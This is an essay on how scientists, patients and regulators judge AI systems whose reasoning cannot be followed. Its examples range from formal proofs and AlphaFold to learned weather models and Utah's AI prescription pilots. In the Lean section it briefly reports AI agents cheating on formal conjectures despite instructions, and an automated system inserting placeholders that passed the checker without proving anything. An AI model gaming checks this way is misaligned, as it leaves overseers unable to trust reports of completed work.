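People who use AI systems encounter small variations on ordinary questions more often than opponents searching for a weakness. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 simple questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four, and those within a family differ in details such as names, the order of clauses or the layout of a picture. The five best models were right on 96 to 98 percent of single tries. When a family counted as right only if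 all 16 tries succeeded, four for each question, these models got an average of 85.8 percent of families right.

The researchers asked each question six times. If c of the six answers are right, the chance that four answers drawn from them are all right is

```
C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)
```

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. With one wrong answer in six, this is 5/15, so a question that scores 83 percent on single tries scores only 33 percent on consistency. A family's score is the product of the scores for its four questions.

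The same average can hide very different patterns of failure. Here are three imaginary models that are all right about 97 percent of the time:

| How the model fails | Families right on all 16 tries |
|---|---|
| Every try has a 3 percent chance of failing | 61% |
| The same 16 questions always fail, each in a different family | 88% |
| The same 16 questions always fail, all in four families | 97% |

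Someone who knows only the average can't tell which of these models she has, so she doesn't know what to expect on a particular question.

The leading models were closest to the middle row, though about half of the shortfall across all 18 models came from questions they sometimes got right. When one of the top 12 models failed any question in a family, it usually failed only one. Failing one question was only weak evidence that a model would fail the others in that family. So a user who has seen a model answer a question correctly can't safely assume that it will answer a near copy correctly.

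In some failures, the model seems to have used a different rule, such as recalling the standard answer to a riddle, which works as well as reasoning until someone changes the riddle. In 8 percent of wrong answers, the model solved the familiar version of a puzzle instead of the altered one it was given, or accepted a false premise.

The 85.8 percent doesn't apply to everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had failed. They also didn't measure people's consistency. People answered the original question in each family once and were right 90.8 percent of the time, less often than the best models. A person with that accuracy whose mistakes were random would get all 16 tries right only about 21 percent of the time.

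### What a failure can show

All of these tests look for cases where rules that agree on familiar inputs give different answers. A wrong answer in such a case shows that the network doesn't reliably follow the law, but not that it has learned nothing of it. People who understand a theory also fail on new cases. Nineteenth-century astronomers who understood Newton's theory very well used it to infer that there was a planet, Vulcan, inside the orbit of Mercury, but no such planet exists. People also make plain mistakes. When Kelly and colleagues asked about a treaty event that had never happened, three of the four people who answered named a real treaty.

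The comparison with Go players is also uneven because the attackers could play KataGo repeatedly while it stayed the same, whereas a human champion would start learning from her first loss. Nobody knows how many such weaknesses a champion would have if she could not learn between games.

Giving a model more time to reason can help distinguish slips from missing abilities. A student who knows the method but has made an arithmetic error will often correct it with more time. When Kelly and colleagues let Google's Gemini 4 Carbon reason for longer, its consistency rose from 55.1 to 97.5 percent on mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 66.8 to 69.9 percent on questions about images. Most of its mathematical failures therefore look like slips, while many of its visual failures probably have a deeper cause.

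Passing these tests is limited evidence that a network learned the law, because another law may fit every case tried so far. Vafa and colleagues note that their method requires researchers to name a candidate law in advance. Without a candidate, researchers can still train several equally accurate networks and look for inputs on which they disagree. At least one network must be wrong on those inputs, and an observation can show which.

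## Cases from sciences that rely on systems no one can follow

The researchers who tested networks on planetary orbits already knew Newton's law, so they could tell when a network had missed it. Scientists who use AI on unsolved problems must decide what to accept from a system whose computation they can't follow, without knowing the answer in advance. Different fields have settled on different tests. Mathematics has the strictest, because a computer can check a proof from beginning to end.

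### Finding a proof and reading it

No one can follow the computation by which a language model finds a proof. That doesn't weaken the proof, because it is a separate text that readers can judge without knowing where the ideas came from.

In November 2026 the computer scientists Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted an algorithm for the minimum spanning tree problem. Given a list of possible roads between towns, each with a cost, the algorithm finds the cheapest set of roads that connects all the towns. It makes no random choices and takes time proportional to the number of roads. Computer scientists had looked for such an algorithm for decades. Khanna and his co-authors wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", and that their own part was to verify, simplify and clarify. No one can follow the computation that produced those ideas, but specialists can now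 read the resulting argument.

Being able to read every step of an algorithm doesn't guarantee understanding it. In 2002 Seth Pettie and Vijaya Ramachandran published an algorithm for the same problem and proved that no method that works by comparing costs could be faster by more than a constant factor. Specialists could follow every line, but nobody knew how fast it was, because nobody knew how fast the best possible method was. If the new algorithm also works only by comparing costs, as the classic version of the problem requires, the 2002 algorithm has always run in linear time.

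In May 2026, a general-purpose model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős had made in 1946 about how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI reported that outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion paper to explain it. According to Park (2026), in *Automation Without Understanding*, they had to discuss, simplify and improve the argument before the field could absorb it.

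### Proofs that a machine has checked

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released results on far more mathematical problems than specialists could absorb in this way. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) puts the number at 372, with 63 percent fully solved and another 27 percent solved in special cases. One result was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimization problems are hard to solve even approximately. The next day, Aaronson wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that this proof had a Lean certificate, but that apparently no human had yet understood it or almost any of the other results.

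Lean is a programming language for proofs. A theorem and its proof look like this:

```
theorem swap (a b : Nat) : a + b = b + a := Nat.add_comm a b
```

The part before `:=` states that a + b = b + a for any two natural numbers. The part after it is the proof, which here cites a fact from Lean's library. A small program called the kernel checks that the proof establishes the statement by the rules of logic. The kernel rejects even a long proof if one step is invalid, however convincing the prose version may be.

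Checking a proof matters more when a model wrote it. The Next Web reports that Google DeepMind ran 100 agents on 71 conjectures written in Lean, and that 14 percent cheated after being told not to. Proof checking is the strongest kind of test in the sciences considered here, because a checked proof covers every case of the theorem, while a test set can only sample a network's behavior.

The kernel can't check whether the formal statement means what the mathematician intended. Suppose someone wants to prove a fact about every number greater than 5, but mistypes the condition as "n > 5 and n < 5". No number meets that condition, so any conclusion follows, and the kernel will accept a one-line proof. Subtler mistakes are also easy to make. In Lean, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives 0, so 3 − 5 = 0, and a user who forgets this may prove a different theorem from the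 one she intended.

Park describes two attempts to formalize the disproof of Erdős's conjecture. In one, Lean's library lacked the number theory the proof needed, and the automated system filled the gap with placeholders that passed the check but proved nothing. The other team finished, but only by assuming the two deepest results without formally proving them. So they proved that the conjecture is false if those two results hold. Mathematicians had established both results long before, so the theorem is sound, but a reader has to look at its statement to see the assumptions.

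Leech and colleagues found that 42 percent of the October results came with a complete Lean certificate. As of 10 October, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Checking a statement takes far less time than checking a proof, but someone who knows the subject still has to do it. By the same date, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level.

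### Whether people must be able to survey a proof

In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colors are enough for any map, using a computer to work through well over a thousand cases. In *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979), Thomas Tymoczko pointed out that no mathematician had surveyed this proof, meaning read through and checked all of it. Mathematicians accepted the computer's part because they believed the program and the machine had worked properly, which is an empirical claim. Tymoczko concluded that accepting the theorem changes the meaning of "proof" and makes something like an experiment part of mathematics.

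Tymoczko imagined a brilliant Martian mathematician named Simon. Simon proves many theorems in the usual way, but later he justifies new ones with the words "Simon says", and the other Martians accept them. Tymoczko thought an appeal to a computer has the same form, except that people have good evidence that computers are reliable.

A language model that states a theorem is much more like Simon than Appel and Haken's program was, because people wrote that program and knew what each line was for. With a Lean certificate, mathematicians only have to trust a small kernel that people wrote and can inspect, rather than the model.

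Paul Teller replied to Tymoczko in *Computer Proof* (1980), arguing that surveying an argument is how people find out whether it is a proof, not part of what makes it one. On this view, computers give people a new way to check proofs but don't change the concept of proof. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker gave a different reply the same year in *The Four-Color Theorem and Mathematical Proof*. They argued that any proof containing a long calculation already depends on the empirical belief that whoever did the calculation made no mistake, so computers didn't introduce a new kind of dependence.

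The classification of finite simple groups, which are the building blocks of all finite symmetries, supports both replies. People wrote its proof without Lean, but it runs to about 15,000 pages by around a hundred authors, so probably no one has surveyed all of it. Mathematicians announced in the early 1980s that the proof was complete, but it had a serious gap, which Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith filled in 2004 with more than a thousand pages of argument. In *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the company Axiom Math announced a computer-checked version, which dozens of AI agents produced in 24 days under the direction of its staff. The work exposed errors in the published arguments, most of them minor.

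Machine checking is therefore a more reliable way to become certain of a proof than surveying it. Tymoczko's requirement that a proof be surveyable still matters for another reason. People who worked through a proof used to learn its ideas, even if they read it for some other purpose, and a mathematician who relies on a certificate skips that step.

### What mathematicians say is missing

In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen reviewed an AI proof in his own field, quantum complexity theory. He acknowledged the Lean proof but wrote that it "doesn't give me any understanding." The write-up explained routine preliminaries at length, then deep in the paper introduced the step he considered crucial as though it were obvious.

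Dana Moshkovitz, who worked toward proving the Unique Games Conjecture for many years, was more specific in text messages that Aaronson published. She complained that the paper relied on previous work without explaining why it could do so "despite impossibility results", which are earlier theorems showing that certain approaches to the problem can't work. The kernel's check had established that the proof gets past those obstacles, but she wanted to know how, because a specialist would use that knowledge to decide what to try next.

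A much easier theorem shows the difference between establishing a fact and seeing why it holds. The sum of the first n odd numbers is n²:

```
1 + 3 + 5 + ... + (2n - 1) = n²
```

The sum of the first n odd numbers is n², which can be proved by induction. The formula holds for n = 1, and if it holds for n, adding the next odd number gives n² + 2n + 1, which is (n + 1)². The proof is valid, but many people understand the result better from a picture in which each odd number is an L-shaped border of tiles that turns a square into the next larger square. Someone who has seen the picture can go on to ask how many blocks it takes to enlarge a cube, a question that is unlikely to occur to someone who has only checked the algebra.

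Aaronson makes the same point about the October results. He has no doubt that if mathematicians came to understand the new ideas in all 372 papers, they could use them to do new things, some of practical value. He adds that people could also leave both the understanding and the applying to AI. Park calls a proof "a product" and understanding "a capacity."

Some of the difficulty comes from the writing, and better exposition would solve it. Yuen wished that OpenAI had spent a couple more prompts on the writing. Moshkovitz couldn't find a clear statement of two key properties in the Unique Games paper, so she asked OpenAI's model Astra, which put one together from claims scattered across the text. Better exposition may not help as much with the central part of the proof, a recursive code that she called "alien craziness". Specialists need to acquire a concept to understand it, and she wrote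 that they have a lot to learn. She still thinks there may be a proof using a more natural code.

OpenAI has largely accepted the criticism about understanding. On 26 October it published a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, which dates from 1991 and concerns how sharply waves can focus. The proof also settles, in every dimension, the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how little room one needs to turn a needle around. A model found the proof on 18 October, and OpenAI had a Lean version the next day. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes the manuscripts released on 26 October as "a form of raw research data". The company asked outside experts to act as "shepherds" and organize groups to understand the results.

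Others object to how OpenAI works. In September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, signed a declaration that Tao published on his blog as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). The Association for Human Mathematics, in its *AHM Statement on OpenAI's October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026), accuses the company of disregarding the norms that keep mathematics trustworthy. Aaronson thinks it untenable to ask companies not to solve open problems, because anyone may try them. In November, Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) still criticized the company's lack of transparency.

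Missing information about the search is a loss, even though it doesn't affect whether the theorems are true. Marcus (2026), in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop*, complained that nobody knew the procedure or the failure rate, so nobody could tell how far the result would carry over outside mathematics. Leech and colleagues have since reported that the model solved 372 of about 4,000 problems, or roughly 9 percent. But OpenAI released the prompts and a summary of the model's attempts for only ten of the proofs. Mathematicians learn a good deal from knowing which approaches fail and why, and a list of successes doesn't include that information.

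### What AlphaFold predicts

Biologists compare predicted protein structures with experiments because they have no kernel that can certify them. A protein is a chain of smaller molecules called amino acids, and it folds into a shape that largely determines what it can do. AlphaFold, a network from Google DeepMind, predicts the shape from the order of the amino acids. One of its main sources of information is the evolution of related proteins in other species, where some positions tend to change together. If position 80 usually becomes negatively charged in species where position 10 has become positively charged, the two positions probably touch in the folded protein. AlphaFold outputs coordinates for the atoms and a confidence score from 0 to 100 for each position.

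The most convincing test of AlphaFold was CASP, a regular competition to predict protein structures that experimenters have worked out but not yet published, so no entrant can look up the answer. Jumper and colleagues reported in *Highly Accurate Protein Structure Prediction with AlphaFold* (2021) that AlphaFold's median error for the protein's backbone was 0.96 angstroms, less than the width of an atom, compared with 2.8 angstroms for the next best method.

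Critics say that this solves only part of the folding problem. AlphaFold predicts the final shape, but biologists also want to know how a chain with an astronomical number of possible shapes reaches the right one, often in a fraction of a second. In *Current Structure Predictors Are Not Learning the Physics of Protein Folding*, Outeiral, Nissley and Deane (2022) derived folding pathways from several structure predictors and compared them with laboratory data on how proteins fold. The pathways contained some information, but they predicted the type of folding less well than a trivial rule based on features such as chain length.

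Newer networks, including AlphaFold 3, also predict where a small molecule will attach to a protein. Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025) tested such networks by altering the amino acids at a binding site so that the molecule should no longer have been able to attach there. The networks often put it in the same place anyway. We would expect this if they had learned which proteins bind which molecules without learning what holds them together.

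There is some evidence, though, that AlphaFold has learned some of the physics of protein folding. Roney and Ovchinnikov (2022) gave it candidate protein shapes without the evolutionary data and found that its confidence scores were good at picking out the more accurate ones. They argue that the network has learned an approximate version of the energy function, which gives the stability of each shape, and that it needs the evolutionary data mainly to direct its search. Even if they are right, biologists can't yet state that physics as a law.

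Lawrence, El-Shazly and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding biology in the age of artificial intelligence*, think that Hempel's deductive model never suited biology, which has few general laws. They suggest that machine learning can help people understand living things in other ways, for instance by compressing information or showing which parts of a system depend on which. They also use an unusual definition of emergence, in which a property of a system is emergent for an observer who can't predict it from the parts, and stops being emergent if she discovers features of the parts that let her predict it. Protein shape used to be a standard example, but it no longer fits either half of the definition neatly, because biologists can now predict it with AlphaFold without having discovered the features that make the prediction possible.

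Biologists have learned a lot of biology from AlphaFold, even though no one can follow its computations. For example, Deneke and colleagues (2024) studied how sperm attach to eggs using a version of AlphaFold that predicts how proteins fit together. It predicted that a little-studied sperm protein, Tmem81, forms a trio with two others that biologists already knew were necessary for fertilization. The team's experiments supported this prediction and showed that male zebrafish and mice without Tmem81 are infertile.

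In Hempel's terms, the network supplied one of the particular conditions, namely that these three proteins fit together. The experiments tested that condition, and any biologist can follow the resulting explanation of why the mutant males are infertile without knowing how AlphaFold arrived at its prediction. This use of an opaque system is easy to defend, because the explanation no longer depends on the network once the experiment is done. A biologist who relies on one of the 200 million or so predicted structures in AlphaFold's public database without doing an experiment is in a weaker position. She has only the confidence score and the network's general record, which is poorer for some kinds of protein. Chakravarty and Porter (2022) studied proteins that switch between two shapes and found that 94 percent of AlphaFold's predictions matched one of the known shapes but not the other.

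### Weather forecasts with and without physics

Weather services can test their forecasts unusually often. A conventional forecasting model divides the atmosphere into millions of boxes and uses equations for motion, heat and moisture to calculate how each box will change over the next few minutes. It repeats this step until the forecast reaches the following week. Instead of using these equations, a learned model trains on decades of past weather to predict the state of the atmosphere some hours ahead, then uses each prediction as the next input.

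*Learning Skillful Medium-Range Global Weather Forecasting* (2023), by Lam and colleagues at Google DeepMind, introduced one of these models, GraphCast. It was more accurate than the leading physical model on 90 percent of 1,380 measures and produced a ten-day forecast in under a minute. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, which runs that physical model, began issuing forecasts from its own learned model in February 2025. The Centre reported gains of up to 20 percent on some measures and said that a forecast used about a thousandth of the energy. In December 2025, the US weather agency NOAA introduced a model based on GraphCast. That model improved forecasts of tropical storms' paths, but its first version was worse at predicting their strength.

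Both agencies kept their physical models running alongside the learned ones. NOAA also combines the two kinds in a single set of forecasts, which it found more accurate than either kind alone. The learned models still depend on physical ones. They train on reconstructions of past weather that combine observations with a physical model, and each new forecast usually starts from an estimate of current conditions made the same way.

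Forecasters compare each forecast with the weather that follows, so a learned model builds a record quickly. But a good score can mislead. Suppose a storm will hit either town A or town B, with equal probability, and the wind will be 20 meters per second in the town it hits and 0 in the other. The table compares two forecasts by their squared error, summed over both towns.

| Forecast | If the storm hits A | If it hits B | Average |
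|---|---|---|---|
| 20 in A, 0 in B | 0 | 800 | 400 |
| 10 in A, 10 in B | 200 | 200 | 200 |

The second forecast has half the error, but it describes weather that can't occur. Networks trained to minimize squared error tend to produce such blurred forecasts, especially several days ahead. Bonavita (2024) examined several learned models in *On Some Limitations of Current Machine Learning Weather Prediction Models* and found that they lacked realistic small-scale detail and broke some of the physical relations between winds and pressure. He suggested that part of the models' accuracy advantage came from this smoothing. Newer models avoid much of the problem by producing many sharp forecasts, some with the storm in A and some with it in B.

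Meteorologists have therefore added tests of whether a model behaves like an atmosphere. Hakim and Masanam (2024) ran Pangu-Weather, a learned model from Huawei, on artificial situations absent from its training data. In one, they added a steady source of heat over the tropics. The model's response looked much like the one that theory predicts, even though its training did not include the theory. Selz and Craig (2023) found that the same model failed to reproduce the butterfly effect, in which tiny differences in today's weather grow rapidly.

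Rare events are the biggest worry. Sun and colleagues (2025) removed all the strongest tropical cyclones from a network's training data, then tested the network on storms of the highest category. It consistently underestimated their strength. Its forecasts were better when they removed strong storms from only one ocean, because it could apply what it had learned from the others. Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that several leading learned models did worse than a physical model on record-breaking heat, cold and wind, though they beat it in ordinary weather.

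We would expect this pattern if the networks had learned only part of the physics, along with regularities that hold in familiar conditions. Physical models also make mistakes with extreme weather, but when one fails, its developers can look for the cause in a particular place, such as the equations for clouds. The developers of a learned model can retrain it and see whether its score improves. Keeping a physical model in use gives forecasters another prediction to compare in extreme weather, when records of ordinary weather are least informative.

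### What AlphaZero taught grandmasters

In *The Industrialization of Research*, Jeannot (2026) fears that science will become like chess, where people trust a program's move "because the engine wins, not because we understand it". He expects we may then need AI to explain theories as well as produce them. Chess also provides the best evidence that human understanding can sometimes catch up.

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, a study of grandmasters, Schut, Been Kim and colleagues (2025) tried to extract ideas from AlphaZero that people didn't have.

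Before it moves, AlphaZero compares many possible continuations. The researchers took positions where it preferred one continuation to another and recorded the numbers inside the network for each. They then looked for a list of weights v such that

```
v · z(preferred line)  ≥  v · z(rejected line)
```

where z is the list of internal numbers and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. They wanted a v with as few nonzero entries as possible. Such a v is a candidate for a concept, because it picks out something that the better continuations share.

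Most candidate concepts were of no use, so the researchers applied two filters. They kept a concept only if it was more typical of AlphaZero's games than of games between strong human players. They also tested whether it could be taught, by training an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated the concept and checking whether that version chose better moves in new positions of the same kind.

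Four grandmasters took part in the final stage. Each first solved a set of puzzles based on a few concepts, then studied similar puzzles with AlphaZero's moves, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. All four improved, by 6 to 42 percentage points. Each set had only about a dozen puzzles, so the smallest gain amounts to one more correct answer.

The study had no comparison group. A fairer test would give other grandmasters the same amount of practice on puzzles unrelated to the concepts and see whether they improved as much. The players might also have improved because they learned to expect strange moves, since AlphaZero's solutions often went against ordinary chess principles. Still, they were some of the best players in the world, and they got better at something their opponents and textbooks had never taught them. Some knowledge beyond current human practice can therefore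 probably be taught.

The study kept only concepts that a weaker network could learn, so its results can't show what share of AlphaZero's knowledge humans could learn.

Evidence from Go suggests that this kind of learning isn't limited to a few experiments. Shin and colleagues (2023) used a strong program to rate more than 5.8 million moves that professional players made between 1950 and 2021. The quality of the moves changed little for decades, then rose after AlphaGo beat a human champion in 2016. Players also began to try more moves that nobody had played before, and these tended to be good. Some players may have memorized the programs' openings, but moves that departed from what the programs had played also improved. The programs still misjudged large rings of stones, so players who trusted them in every position would have picked up these errors too.

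### Whether a successful case justifies the next one

In all of these fields, people accepted a test where they might once have asked for an explanation, and they mostly got what they wanted. But these cases are famous because they went well, so they are weak evidence that people were right to accept a test or that others should do the same.

Google Flu Trends was less successful. From 2008, it used Google searches to estimate how many Americans were seeing a doctor about flu. Its estimates closely matched the official figures at first, though nobody could say exactly why particular searches correlated with flu. Lazer and colleagues (2014) found in *The Parable of Google Flu* that it had overestimated flu levels in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. Judged only on its early years, it would have seemed a success for prediction without explanation.

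A case can show that people relied on a test and what happened afterwards, but a good outcome doesn't show that they were justified. That depends on the evidence they had at the time and how much harm a mistake could have done. A weather service that adopts a learned model finds out within days if it is wrong, and has another model to fall back on. A biologist can usually do an experiment before anyone takes a drug. People who copy these decisions without such safeguards are relying on results that others got under easier conditions.

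It is also hard to know what was lost in the substitution, because nobody knows what would have happened otherwise. Moshkovitz may be right that the Unique Games Conjecture has a natural proof that people would understand more easily. Now that a certified proof exists, some mathematicians will have less reason to look for another, while others may find one sooner because they know the conjecture is true.

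## Surveys and deployed systems: what is accepted in place of understanding

Scientists who use an opaque system can often check its results by running an experiment or, if it forecasts the weather, by waiting to see whether the forecast was right. Patients and loan applicants usually can't check the results themselves and have to rely on other people's evidence. Researchers have asked thousands of people what they would want in that position.

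*Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies with 2,475 people in the United States and Britain. The researchers called an AI explainable if people could explain its decisions in non-technical terms, and asked how important this was "even if it performs accurately". On a scale from 1 to 5, the average answer was about 3.7 in both countries. People cared about explanations most for parole decisions and least for programs that organize photographs. They also cared more when the stakes were high, or when the AI was rationing something scarce, such as vaccines.

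In two of the studies, people had to trade accuracy against explainability. They set a slider between an AI that was "completely accurate" but "not at all explainable" and one that was completely explainable but not at all accurate. On average, they set it nearer to accuracy, and nearer still when the stakes were high, even though high stakes had also made explanations seem more important. In the larger study, with 1,344 Americans, the effect of stakes was tiny, and the average setting was only about a quarter of a standard deviation from the midpoint, so many answers must have favored explainability.

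The slider favors accuracy, because nobody could use an AI that is "not at all accurate", however well someone explained it. Accuracy may also have been more attractive because Nussberger and colleagues had told people that a more accurate AI makes fewer mistakes, a problem they acknowledge.

### How the question changes the answer

Busch, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025), in *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients*, surveyed 13,806 patients at 74 hospitals in 43 countries. When asked to choose, 70.2 percent of those who answered preferred an AI with "a high degree of accuracy" whose decisions people could follow over one with "a higher accuracy" whose decisions they couldn't. The share ranged from 63 percent in Asia to 81 percent in South America.

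The question didn't specify how much the accuracy differed, so one patient could have been weighing 95 percent against 96 and another 80 against 99. The sample also consisted of whoever filled in a form at the hospital, and 72 percent of them said they knew little or nothing about AI.

People given time to discuss the question favored accuracy over explainability, at least in medicine. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer et al., 2021) reports on two British citizens' juries of 18 people, which met for five days each. According to *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* (2026), 86 to 92 percent preferred accuracy in the healthcare cases. In the other cases, jurors valued explainability at least as much, partly because explanations help people learn and improve their prospects. A patient mostly needs the diagnosis to be right, but someone turned down for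 a job can use an explanation to do better next time.

Other researchers use choice experiments, in which people choose between imaginary systems that differ in several features at once, and the researchers estimate how much each feature influenced the choices. Toh, Chan and colleagues (2025) ran one with 596 people in Singapore, reported in *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*. Explainability accounted for 27.7 percent of the total importance, and the quality of the AI's suggestions for only about 9 percent. But every AI in the experiment was at least as good as a doctor, so nobody had to risk worse care to get an explanation.

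This matters because of how researchers usually calculate importance. They take the difference in appeal between a feature's best and worst versions, then divide it by the sum of those differences for all the features. Suppose a man gives one point of appeal to every ten percentage points of accuracy and two points to a clear explanation:

| Accuracy of the systems on offer | Difference due to accuracy | Difference due to explanation | Importance of accuracy |
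|---|---|---|---|
| 60 to 100 percent | 4 | 2 | 67% |
| 90 to 100 percent | 1 | 2 | 33% |

His values are the same in both rows, but accuracy goes from being twice as important as an explanation to half as important.

*Preferences for AI-Enabled Health Care Technologies* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 28 choice experiments with patients, clinicians and the public. Effectiveness mattered most in 17 of the 30 settings. Explainability ranked first in a South African study and last in a Chinese one. Fewer than half of the studies included explainability, so it could not have ranked first in the others.

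*Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* describes a survey about skin disease in which respondents put explainability slightly ahead of diagnostic accuracy. Of those surveyed, 41.6 percent said they wouldn't rely on an AI if neither they nor their doctor could trace how it decided. Together, these studies show how people choose among particular offers, but not how much accuracy people in general would give up for an explanation.

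### What people accept instead

*Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that left out explainability, so its results show what people look for when they are offered no explanation. The researchers asked 3,000 American adults to imagine having a rash that an AI would diagnose from a photograph. Each person saw six pairs of visits and chose one visit from each pair. The table shows how much each feature of a visit raised the chance that people would choose that visit.

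| Feature | Increase in percentage points |
|---|---|
| AI better than a specialist (compared with worse than a general practitioner) | 32.5 |
| AI as good as a general practitioner (same comparison) | 19.1 |
| A clinician present | 18.4 |
| AI trained on representative data (compared with no information) | 11.9 |
| Approval by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | 11.1 |
| Certification by the Mayo Clinic, a well-known hospital | 11.1 |
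| Certification by the local hospital | 7.8 |

Performance mattered most, and a clinician's presence mattered more than any official approval. Local certification mattered least, although a local test is the best protection against a network that has learned something specific to another hospital. Bracic and colleagues add that patients rarely receive any of this information.

Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, removed the trade-off with accuracy by telling 150 Americans that three AI systems were equally accurate. The first system couldn't explain its reasoning. The second and third both explained theirs accurately, but the second's reasoning could feel foreign, while the third reasoned the way "a thoughtful, informed person" would. Clear majorities chose the third system in 5 of 16 areas, including medical allocation, bail and military targeting. People were most likely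 to have no preference among the systems for weather forecasts and scheduling meetings.

The description makes the humanlike system sound appealing, since few people would object to a thoughtful, informed person. Surprisingly, this system still didn't win a clear majority in the other 11 areas, where choosing it would not have reduced accuracy.

Doctors may care less about explanations than patients do. For *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications* (2025), Hughes-Noehrer, Channer and colleagues interviewed 23 British clinicians about programs that read electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity). Most didn't need to know how a future AI reached its decision if someone guaranteed high accuracy. One said that in a busy clinic "I actually want to know less".

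Most of the same clinicians distrusted the programs they already had. One recalled being terrified when a machine reported a heart attack that the clinician couldn't see on the recording. Nobody can guarantee the accuracy of a real system, so the interviews mainly show what clinicians would accept from an ideal one.

### Whether people do what they say

Answers to hypothetical questions may not predict behavior. *Healthcare AI, explainability, and the human-machine relationship* (2025) describes an experiment by Nagendran and colleagues on doctors' prescriptions. AI advice strongly influenced the doctors, but adding an explanation didn't increase its influence. The doctors' estimates of how much the explanations had influenced them were unrelated to the actual influence.

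People who want accuracy may still reject accurate judgments. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), 373 people decided with an AI's help whether statements were lies. They followed a more accurate AI more often, as the surveys would suggest, but they tended to reject its confident judgments that someone was lying. Their involvement either made the results worse than the AI's own or made no difference. One possible reason is that accusing someone of lying has social consequences, which people wouldn't think of when asked about accuracy in general.

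Even an accurate survey of people's preferences can't show whether they are justified. Hase and Bansal found that people couldn't tell which explanations would help them predict a model's output, so patients may want explanations that wouldn't help them. They may also accept a test record too short to reveal a dangerous fault.

### AI prescriptions in Utah

In October 2026, as Bruce (2026) reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, Utah allowed an AI from the company Nolla Health to write first prescriptions for acne. Patients fill in a questionnaire and scan their faces with a phone, and the AI chooses a treatment. The pilot reduces physicians' involvement in stages:

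| Stage | Patients | What physicians do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 100 | Approve every prescription before the patient receives it |
| 2 | Up to 500 | Review every prescription afterwards |
| 3 | Later patients | Review a sample |

Accounts differ on how cases are reviewed in the last stage. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes weekly reviews of a sample, while ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) describes reviews of a 10 percent sample each month, plus every case with a side effect. To move to the next stage, the company needs 95 percent agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval.

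None of these conditions requires anyone to know how the AI chooses a treatment. The state relies instead on a growing track record and a short list of options approved in advance, all of them creams or other skin treatments. The AI can choose only from this list, and the pilot excludes severe acne. The list partly substitutes for understanding, because nobody has to anticipate every strange prescription the AI might invent, but it doesn't protect a patient who has another condition mistaken for acne.

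The record will be short at first. If physicians agree with 95 of the first 100 prescriptions, the true rate of agreement could easily be anywhere from 89 to 98 percent. If 500 patients have no serious adverse events, the state can be 95 percent confident only that such events affect fewer than about 1 patient in 170. Once physicians check only one prescription in ten, they will come across a mistake that affects one in 1,000 about once in every 10,000 prescriptions, unless patients report it. Agreement with physicians also doesn't show that a treatment was right, just as the mammography network's agreement with experts didn't show that the experts were right.

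Utah had already tried a similar arrangement with the company Doctronic, whose AI has renewed prescriptions for chronic conditions since January 2026. According to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, physicians check the first 250 renewals for each class of drug, and about 10 percent of those after that.

The state's own medical licensing board didn't accept this. It urged the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot in April, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program*. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The state had nevertheless added three more pilots by October, including Nolla's. The department says that a pilot agreement is not an endorsement of the technology, and that the 12-month trials are meant to gather data before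 the state makes policy. Permission to run a trial is therefore weak evidence that the state considers the AI safe.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act regulates "high-risk" systems, including many used in medicine, hiring and credit. Article 13 requires their makers to supply instructions that cover accuracy, known limits and foreseeable risks, so that the organizations using a system can interpret its output. Article 14 requires human oversight by people who understand the system's abilities and limits and can override or stop it. Neither article requires anyone to be able to follow the system's computation.

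Article 86 comes closer to requiring an explanation. Someone significantly harmed by a decision based on certain high-risk systems can ask the organization to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. An employer could arguably comply by saying that the system gave an applicant a low score for experience, without knowing how the network computed it. The article covers listed uses such as hiring and credit, so it generally wouldn't help a patient whose scan a medical device had misread.

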